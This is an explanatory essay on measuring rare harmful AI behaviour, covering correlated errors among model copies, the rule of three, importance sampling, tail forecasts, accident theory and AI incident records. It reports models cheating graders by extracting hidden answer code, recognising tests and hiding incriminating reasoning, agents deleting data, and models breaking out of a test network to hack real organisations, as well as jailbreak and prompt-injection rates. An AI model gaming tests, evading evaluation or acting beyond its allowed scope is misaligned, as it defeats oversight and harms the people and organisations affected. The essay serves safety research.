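Real copies lie between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of language models on 50 forecasting questions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always fail together. If each copy is wrong 30% of the time, that correlation means that when one copy gets a question wrong, a second does too about 78% of the time. Ten copies contributed about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters.

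Shared difficulty can account for some of this agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither influences the other. How correlated they look therefore depends on the baseline used for expected agreement. This matters for deciding whether a different model would do better, but a thousand copies of one model can still all fail on the same hard problem.

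Using models from different companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company. If this holds more widely, progress in AI could make simultaneous failure more likely even as each model becomes more reliable.

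People may also choose shared systems for good reasons. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can reach every application that depends on it.

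An attacker can also make errors more consistent by choosing the input. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers gave language models a graduate economics exam and added a misleading detail to some of the questions. Among models that reason by default, the added details lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points but repeatability by only 1.5. Someone who finds such an input can expect it to work on many copies of a model, even if the model's ordinary errors are scattered.

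*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers such losses from an insurer's point of view. It lists universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards of many models) and malicious instructions that spread between AI agents. It also notes that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale, and that AI companies run several families of models with different weaknesses. That variety limits the damage from a fault in one family, but it offers less protection against an attacker who first tests an input on all of them.

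## How the frequency of rare harmful behaviour is measured

The comparison of shared and independent failures assumed a 0.001 probability that a copy fails today. For a real system, someone has to measure that probability, and the worst behaviours may be too rare to appear in any test. A developer who has seen no harm in a million runs can't tell from those runs whether p, the fraction of runs that are harmful in use, is one in a million, one in a billion or zero.

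### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and none of them causes harm. If the true harmful fraction is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and by convention statisticians rule out values of p that would make it less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

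Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. The rule works well for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for a margin of error does not work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero.

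One million clean tests therefore give an upper bound of three in a million. If people use the system a billion times a day, that bound still allows 3,000 harmful events a day. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take 3 billion clean tests, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 trillion. In general, lowering it to one event over a given period takes three times as many clean tests as there will be uses in that period.

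The true value of p may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show this. Suppose an engineer thinks before testing that p is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. A million tests without a failure nearly rule out the larger value, which would have produced about ten failures. If the two equally likely values are instead 10^-7 and 10^-9, the same tests raise the probability of the smaller one only from 50% to about 52%. A claim that p is one in a billion after a million such tests therefore rests mostly on other evidence.

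### Software that has to be almost perfect

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of measuring very rare failures long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10^-9. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. Running ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allowed, would shorten the wait to 114,000 years.

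Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement still requires too much testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that reads ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

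Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This helps less than it would if failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Shared failures are hard to rule out by testing in more reliable programs. If two versions failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

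Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. AI developers can also run far more copies than aircraft engineers could. By the same formula, a million copies would cut the testing time from 1.1 million years to just over one year. Somebody would still have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

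One alternative is to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such proofs, and that the proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system to suit them. The system should have few interacting parts, and their failures should be simple to describe. Engineers then need statistics only for physical faults, such as worn-out components, which are easier to measure. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can show whether proof is better than voting at this level of reliability, so the choice must be based on reasoning or extrapolation.

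*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

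A language model is hard to prove safe because it has billions of interacting parameters and nobody can write "causes no serious harm" as a formal specification. Design can still help by limiting what the model controls. At the crossroads with four lights, for example, a simple relay that cuts the power whenever crossing roads both have a green light prevents all nine dangerous combinations, whatever the software does. Engineers can check the relay without knowing p for the software.

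### Estimating what random tests never find

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its next output. They first ran 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would rarely produce the token.

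The first approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a prompt contains two particular words, and each word appears independently in one prompt out of 1,000. The true probability of misbehaviour is 10^-6. A tester writes prompts in which each word independently appears half the time, so a quarter of them cause the misbehaviour. Each word is now 500 times as common as in ordinary prompts, so each failure is given a weight of 1/500 × 1/500, or 4 × 10^-6. Since a quarter of the prompts fail, the estimate is a quarter of that weight, or 10^-6, which matches the true probability. A thousand prompts are enough to estimate it fairly accurately.

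If p(x) is the normal probability of a prompt x and q(x) is its probability under the altered sampling, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). Real models have no ready-made list of dangerous words, so Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how replacing a token would change the target's score. One version adjusted each position in the prompt separately. The other changed one token at a time in a prompt it had already built, so it could find tokens that produce the failure only in combination.

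The second approach, activation extrapolation, works even if no one has found a failure. Just before one of these models chooses its next token, its internal state is a list of 512 numbers. The researchers recorded this list for many random prompts and split each list into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part could have occurred with any second part, so n lists yield n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 lists. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would make the model choose the target token.

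Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Adjusting positions separately worked better in the smaller models, while searching for combinations worked better in the larger ones. But importance sampling can be badly wrong with no sign of the error. If a third word also triggers the misbehaviour and the altered prompts rarely include it, the estimate will usually be too low.

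Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because the probability of some failures is easy to estimate even when the inputs that cause them are nearly impossible to find. For example, nobody can work backwards from a cryptographic hash function's output to an input that produces it, but it's reasonable to assume that all outputs are about equally likely. Their experiment is far from measuring catastrophic behaviour, because it concerns single tokens, which a developer could block, while harmful plans involve long sequences of text and action.

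Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past safeguards, and collected 10,000 replies to each request. The table shows how many requests led to a harmful reply.

| Model | In one reply | At least once in 10,000 replies |
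|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid collecting so many replies, the researchers changed a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled replies from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the normal model was to write it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 (0.01%) from 500 replies. By the rule of three, 500 replies from the normal model with no harmful ones among them would only have shown that the probability was below 0.6%.

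These are probabilities of harm given a harmful request. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request and the model complies with one such request in 10,000, the harmful fraction of all conversations is 10^-8. Innocent rephrasings of a request sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from the worst of a sample

A developer can also test a small sample of queries and use the results to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Two queries that both produce refusals in a test may have elicitation probabilities of 10^-3 and 10^-12, and the first is much more concerning.

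A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so the researchers could calculate the elicitation probability of one specific reply without waiting for it to appear. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and kept the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fitted a line to the ten scores and extended it.

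Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The exponent has halved, and if the line is straight, it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-8 | measured |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
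| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | forecast |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing but refusals.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure people. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

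In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers collected whole replies from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. A model's choice between two options may differ from what it does when it isn't given options.

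The researchers can't use the line to predict harmful behaviour from a kind of query that is missing from the sample. If one query in 50,000 is in an obscure format that defeats the model's safeguards, a sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of not including it, and the ten highest scores may show no sign of it. The researchers also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

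### What developers' published rates count

The closest thing to a published estimate of p comes from replaying real conversations, the method of Williams and colleagues. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Even if all the conversations had involved one model, a behaviour that never appeared could still occur twice in a million replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the method loses resolution for very rare events, and instead estimates how often 12 models would use up extreme amounts of computing resources. It reports that the answer varies substantially with both the model and the assumed mix of prompts.

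Most other rates come from special tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported several such rates for it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier model in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, down from 48% | Cases in which the model went beyond the target it was allowed to work on | One purpose-built test with difficult or impossible tasks |
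| 0.21%, down from 3.77% | Queries on which malicious instructions hidden in other people's content misled the model | Attacks by OpenAI's own automated attacker |
| About half as many as before | Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | A simulation of over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks |

None of these figures is the probability that an ordinary conversation causes harm. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. If it came from 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

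### How the estimates can fail

All these methods assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Even when they do, the results can be misleading if the tests aren't independent. Suppose a developer runs a million tests by collecting 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt either always causes harm or never does. There are then only 1,000 independent tests, so the upper bound is 0.3%, a thousand times higher than if the developer counted all million as independent.

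Graders also make mistakes, and when harmful replies are this rare, even a small error rate can distort the results. Angell and colleagues used another AI model as the grader. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful reply in 10,000, even if the model never produced any. The figure of 17.9% for Olmo suggests that their grader's false alarms were much rarer than this, at least on that model's replies. Graders can also miss harmful replies, which makes harm look rarer than it is. If a grader catches only half of the harmful replies, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

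Models can also exploit the grading. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. A grader that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success.

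A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to the news site Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. Two months later, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. These findings could understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

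Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, and recognises a random 41% of a million tests. If it also shows no harmful behaviour in the other 590,000, those tests give an upper bound of about five in a million on the rate of such behaviour. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a test that offers an AI control of a power grid looks much more contrived than a request for a recipe. The model might recognise nearly every test of catastrophic behaviour, and a clean record would then be little evidence that such behaviour is rare, however many tests it contained. Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognise, but only for situations that have already come up.

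### Unlimited situations and chosen ones

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks testing is hopeless for a more basic reason. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, he argues that a language model can face an unlimited number of situations, and any set of tests covers a vanishingly small fraction of them. He compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the same argument works with any later date.

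The number of possible situations doesn't affect how accurately testing can measure the harmful fraction in ordinary use. That fraction is an average over situations, weighted by how often they occur, and the bound given by the rule of three depends only on the number of tests. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a country of 300 million people as for one of 3 million. If the tests are a random sample of real use, the situations they miss are mostly ones that rarely occur.

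Arvan's example avoids this reply because no sample taken before the date can include what happens after it. That alone is a weak reason for alarm, since one could suppose that anything, such as a bridge, will fail after some date. The concern is more serious when the system has a motive to change its behaviour. A scheming model would have a reason to wait for a real chance of power, and Arvan points out that no safety test has given a language model one. Past use has included no such chances either, so an average over past use gives them no weight.

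An attacker can produce a harmful behaviour far more often than it occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only after one nonsensical phrase, which ordinary users type once in a trillion conversations. Then p is 10^-12, and a developer who reports a negligible risk of accident is right. But an attacker who finds the phrase gets the dangerous help every time. Jones and colleagues object to searching directly for bad behaviour because a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice. Those cases are the most important ones for an attacker. Their forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies.

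A more relevant measure is the chance that a model withstands every one of a given number of attempts. OpenAI reports this for attackers that adjust their strategy as they go. If hidden instructions succeed 0.21% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might do worse if the same defence stops every attempt, or better if they learn from their failures.

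Even that measure applies only to the attackers tested. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding bad inputs can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights, so a developer who measures a rare behaviour this way also gets examples to train against. But they add that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others.

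## What the record of accidents and attacks shows

Testers can try only the situations and attackers they think of. The record of real accidents and attacks includes many that nobody had thought of, such as a valve that someone forgot to reopen or a bear that climbed the fence of an air base. It also shows how much harm reached people, which few tests of software or networks measure.

### Normal accidents

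The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The interactions in these systems are complex, so a failure in one part can affect other parts in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a fault can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Nuclear power stations and chemical plants have both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, while a university is complex but coupled loosely enough that a problem in one department can usually wait. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because the design makes them inevitable in the long run, not because they are frequent.

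His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, probably because workers clearing a blocked filter had let water into an air line that controlled some valves. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves on their pipes closed after a test. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed.

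The relief valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core, and the operators inferred from a gauge elsewhere in the system that there was too much, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but hardly any radioactive material reached the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives.

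An invented example shows why such coincidences are hard to prevent. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each independently fails on one day in 10,000. Any particular three parts fail on the same day once in 10^12 days. But there are about 166 million sets of three, so some set fails about once in 16 years. If one set in 1,000 is dangerous, a single plant has a dangerous coincidence about once in 16,000 years, and 400 plants have one about every 41 years.

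Perrow thought that better management could not solve the problem. Operators need to use their own judgement when interactions are complex, because nobody can write instructions for every combination of faults, but they need central control and strict drill when coupling is tight, because there is no time to improvise. An organisation can't fully provide both, and extra safety devices add more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

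### Organisations with long safe records

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations switch between central control and local judgement. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when aircraft are landing about a minute apart, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. Crews also train constantly and check each other's work.

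If such habits made every part in the invented plant fail a tenth as often, triple failures would become a thousand times rarer, and the 400 plants would have a dangerous coincidence about once in 41,000 years. This assumes that the parts still fail independently, but a tired crew or a bad maintenance contractor could easily cause several to fail together.

Nancy Leveson and colleagues replied in 2009 that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are less tightly coupled than they appear, since controllers can delay take-offs or hold aircraft in the air. They also distinguished reliability from safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, probably because its software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing and shut down the engines. Both the legs and the software did what their specifications required, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

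The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but he found a long list of near misses, including one in which a defence against attack almost caused a serious accident. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at another base, in Wisconsin, turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights.

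Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that Perrow's theory explains very few accidents and may not even explain Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had cut back the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. Engineers who saw the danger failed to get a clear warning to other plants. One memo might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, which is a strong objection to the claim that it was unavoidable. Perrow's theory is more convincing for large numbers of systems over long periods, because some warnings will always get lost.

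### How unevenly harm is distributed

Counting accidents is a poor way to estimate harm if a few of them do most of the damage. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman included 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002 in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). The average blackout cut off about 254,000 customers and the largest 7.5 million. For blackouts above about 230,000 customers, the probability that one exceeds a size x is roughly

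P(size > x) = (x/230,000)^−1.3.

By this formula, one large blackout in 20 cuts off more than 2.3 million customers, and one in 400 cuts off more than 23 million. If the sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with the same minimum and average, about one in 15 would exceed 2.3 million, but only one in eight trillion would exceed 23 million. Under the power law, the largest 1% of these blackouts account for about 35% of the customers cut off.

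The fit is based on only about 60 blackouts, and other heavy-tailed curves match the data nearly as well. The exponent might be as low as 1.0 rather than 1.3, and the formula would then have no finite average. A long run of ordinary blackouts is therefore a poor guide to the worst one to expect.

Cascades are one reason for the heavy tail. When a transmission line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them. If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, and λ is less than one, an initial failure leads to 1/(1 − λ) failures in total, on average. That is 2 if λ is 0.5 and 20 if λ is 0.95. Spare capacity costs money, so companies have a reason to run their lines closer to the limit, where λ is higher. Another possible explanation for the heavy tail is highly optimised tolerance, the tuning of a system to expected faults.

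Deliberate attacks have a similar distribution. Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found an exponent of about 1.4. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 during that period. An attack on that scale was therefore not extremely unlikely, although no earlier attack in the record was nearly as deadly.

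### Accidents and attacks in the same field

The table compares accidents with attacks in three fields. The airline figures come from the International Air Transport Association, which leaves deliberate acts out of its accident totals.

| Event | Type | Exposure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Accident | About 8.5 million computers | About $5.4 billion for large US companies |
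| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | About 49,000 computers at one company alone | Over $10 billion worldwide |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Accident (disputed) | Over 500,000 people | At least 3,787 deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | Attack | About 6,000 people needed medical care | Just over 20 deaths |
| Airline accidents, 2015 | Accident | 4 fatal accidents in 37.6 million flights | 136 deaths |
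| Deliberate airline crashes, 2015 | Attack | 2 in the same 37.6 million flights | 374 deaths |

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers an update that made its program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. This crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already failed. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

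NotPetya also spread through a trusted update. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in a Ukrainian accounting program, and it scrambled the contents of computers beyond recovery. A White House adviser confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk, which had an office in Ukraine, had to rebuild about 49,000 machines and lost between $250 million and $300 million, or $5,000 to $6,000 per machine. Dividing the $5.4 billion by all 8.5 million computers gives about $640 per machine for the CrowdStrike failure, which is too low because the $5.4 billion omits smaller companies and other countries. Even so, the attack probably did several times as much harm per machine, since its makers designed it to destroy data. The accident reached far more machines because CrowdStrike had customers around the world and updated them all at once.

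The chemical cases differ mainly in how much poison was already on site. At Bhopal in India, water got into a tank that held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, an ingredient of pesticides. The cooling system was off, the equipment for neutralising escaping gas did not work properly, and thousands of people were asleep in crowded housing nearby. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both trained chemists and a factory in which it planned to make 70 tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent. It used only a few kilograms of impure sarin in the Tokyo underground, in plastic bags that members pierced with umbrellas.

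Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the Bhopal plant, maintains that an angry worker deliberately let water into a storage tank. Most other investigators blame poor maintenance and careless pipe cleaning. If the company is right, the saboteur needed only a water hose, because the plant had already made and stored the poison. In 1938 Chinese troops also exploited an existing hazard when they broke the dikes of the Yellow River to stop the Japanese army. The floods and the famine that followed killed several hundred thousand people by most estimates. The accidental collapse of China's Banqiao dam and others in 1975 killed between 26,000 and about 230,000 people.

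A large store of poison isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. Perrow later called this the Union Carbide factor. Chemical plants often leak, but a disaster like Bhopal also requires a very toxic gas, the right wind, a dense population and no warning. In August 1985 a leak of a less toxic chemical from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital and killed nobody. Most industrial accidents lack at least one of these conditions. An attacker can choose the time and place, but Aum Shinrikyo did so and still killed relatively few people.

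In aviation, whether accidents or attacks kill more people depends on the year. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings aircraft in the French Alps and a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt. There were twice as many fatal accidents that year, but they killed an average of 34 people each, compared with 187 for the two attacks. In 2018 accidents killed 523 people and attackers destroyed no airliner. Over the history of passenger jets, accidents have killed far more people on board than attacks have. But the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them on the ground, about five times as many as the deadliest aviation accident, a collision in Tenerife in 1977.

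The exposure figures make these comparisons possible and show that the outcomes had different causes. Airlines have removed one cause of accidents after another, so even a couple of attacks can now kill more people than a year's accidents. CrowdStrike's reach made a trivial error very expensive, and the poison stored at Bhopal made a local error deadly. Attackers can use the same reach and the same stores of poison if they can gain access to them. Without these details, a general comparison of accidents and attacks would mostly reflect which cases somebody chose to include.

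### What AI incident reports count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection based largely on news reports, held more than 1,200 cases by late 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups them by six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
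| Harm by design | Apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes |
| Misuse | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT to write deceptive messages |
| Attacks on AI systems | Prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | A program in Arkansas that miscalculated home care for over 19% of recipients |
| Failures of human oversight | British authorities cancelling visas after staff trusted a program that flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious |
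| Integration harm | A gunshot detector in Chicago that worked but kept police from emergency calls |

Hoffmann then classified 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional. Another 48 were either harm by design, where someone builds a harmful system, or misuse of an ordinary one, but she couldn't tell which. Both are intentional, so deliberate harm made up at least about a quarter of the sample. Most attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that hurt nobody.

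These proportions don't show how common each kind of harm is. Journalists prefer striking stories, and Hoffmann expects this to make misuse look more common than duller problems such as an unfair work schedule. Her rule for classifying intent has the opposite effect, since she counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. The database also leaves out harms that build up gradually and cases that companies never disclose. It counts incidents without dividing by the number of times people used each system, so it can't show what fraction of uses caused harm.

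Counting incidents also gives a wrongful arrest the same weight as a fake picture. If the harm from AI is as heavy-tailed as the harm from blackouts, one future incident could do more harm than all those in the database combined. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm had so far been only weakly related to how capable a system was, and that simple programs had done much of the damage. This is a fair description of the past, but most of those systems could not act on their own.

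### Agents that did damage by mistake

More recent cases involve AI agents that can delete files and run programs. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds, as Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. The founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), apparently about the same case, describes the loss as temporary.

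Another agent reportedly wiped a finished television season from a production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a third deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled junctions, which are folders that link to other places on a disk. These failures resemble the industrial accidents that the hot mess paper predicted. Small errors were enough to cause them because people had already given the agents permission to delete important data.

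The most serious cases came from security tests. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found that its own models had broken into three real organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The models' task was to find secret information hidden in another network, which their instructions described as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left internet access open.

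During cyber evaluations, one AI model got into a production database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). The models relied on ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the incidents, and that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

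A fourth case, from January 2026, was found later because the first search had missed some of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to security, which found no other case as serious. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The fraction must have been much higher among runs in which a model had a live connection and came across a real system. Each of these harmful fractions is correct for a different way of sampling runs.

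Nobody wanted to attack these organisations, so the incidents began as accidents. But the models didn't get in by chance. They were searching for a way in, and the mistake was in where they could search. ABC News reports that the older models kept going after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped. A court would probably call a person who kept going like that reckless. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal of its own, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as to the open connection.

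### More attempts on old weaknesses

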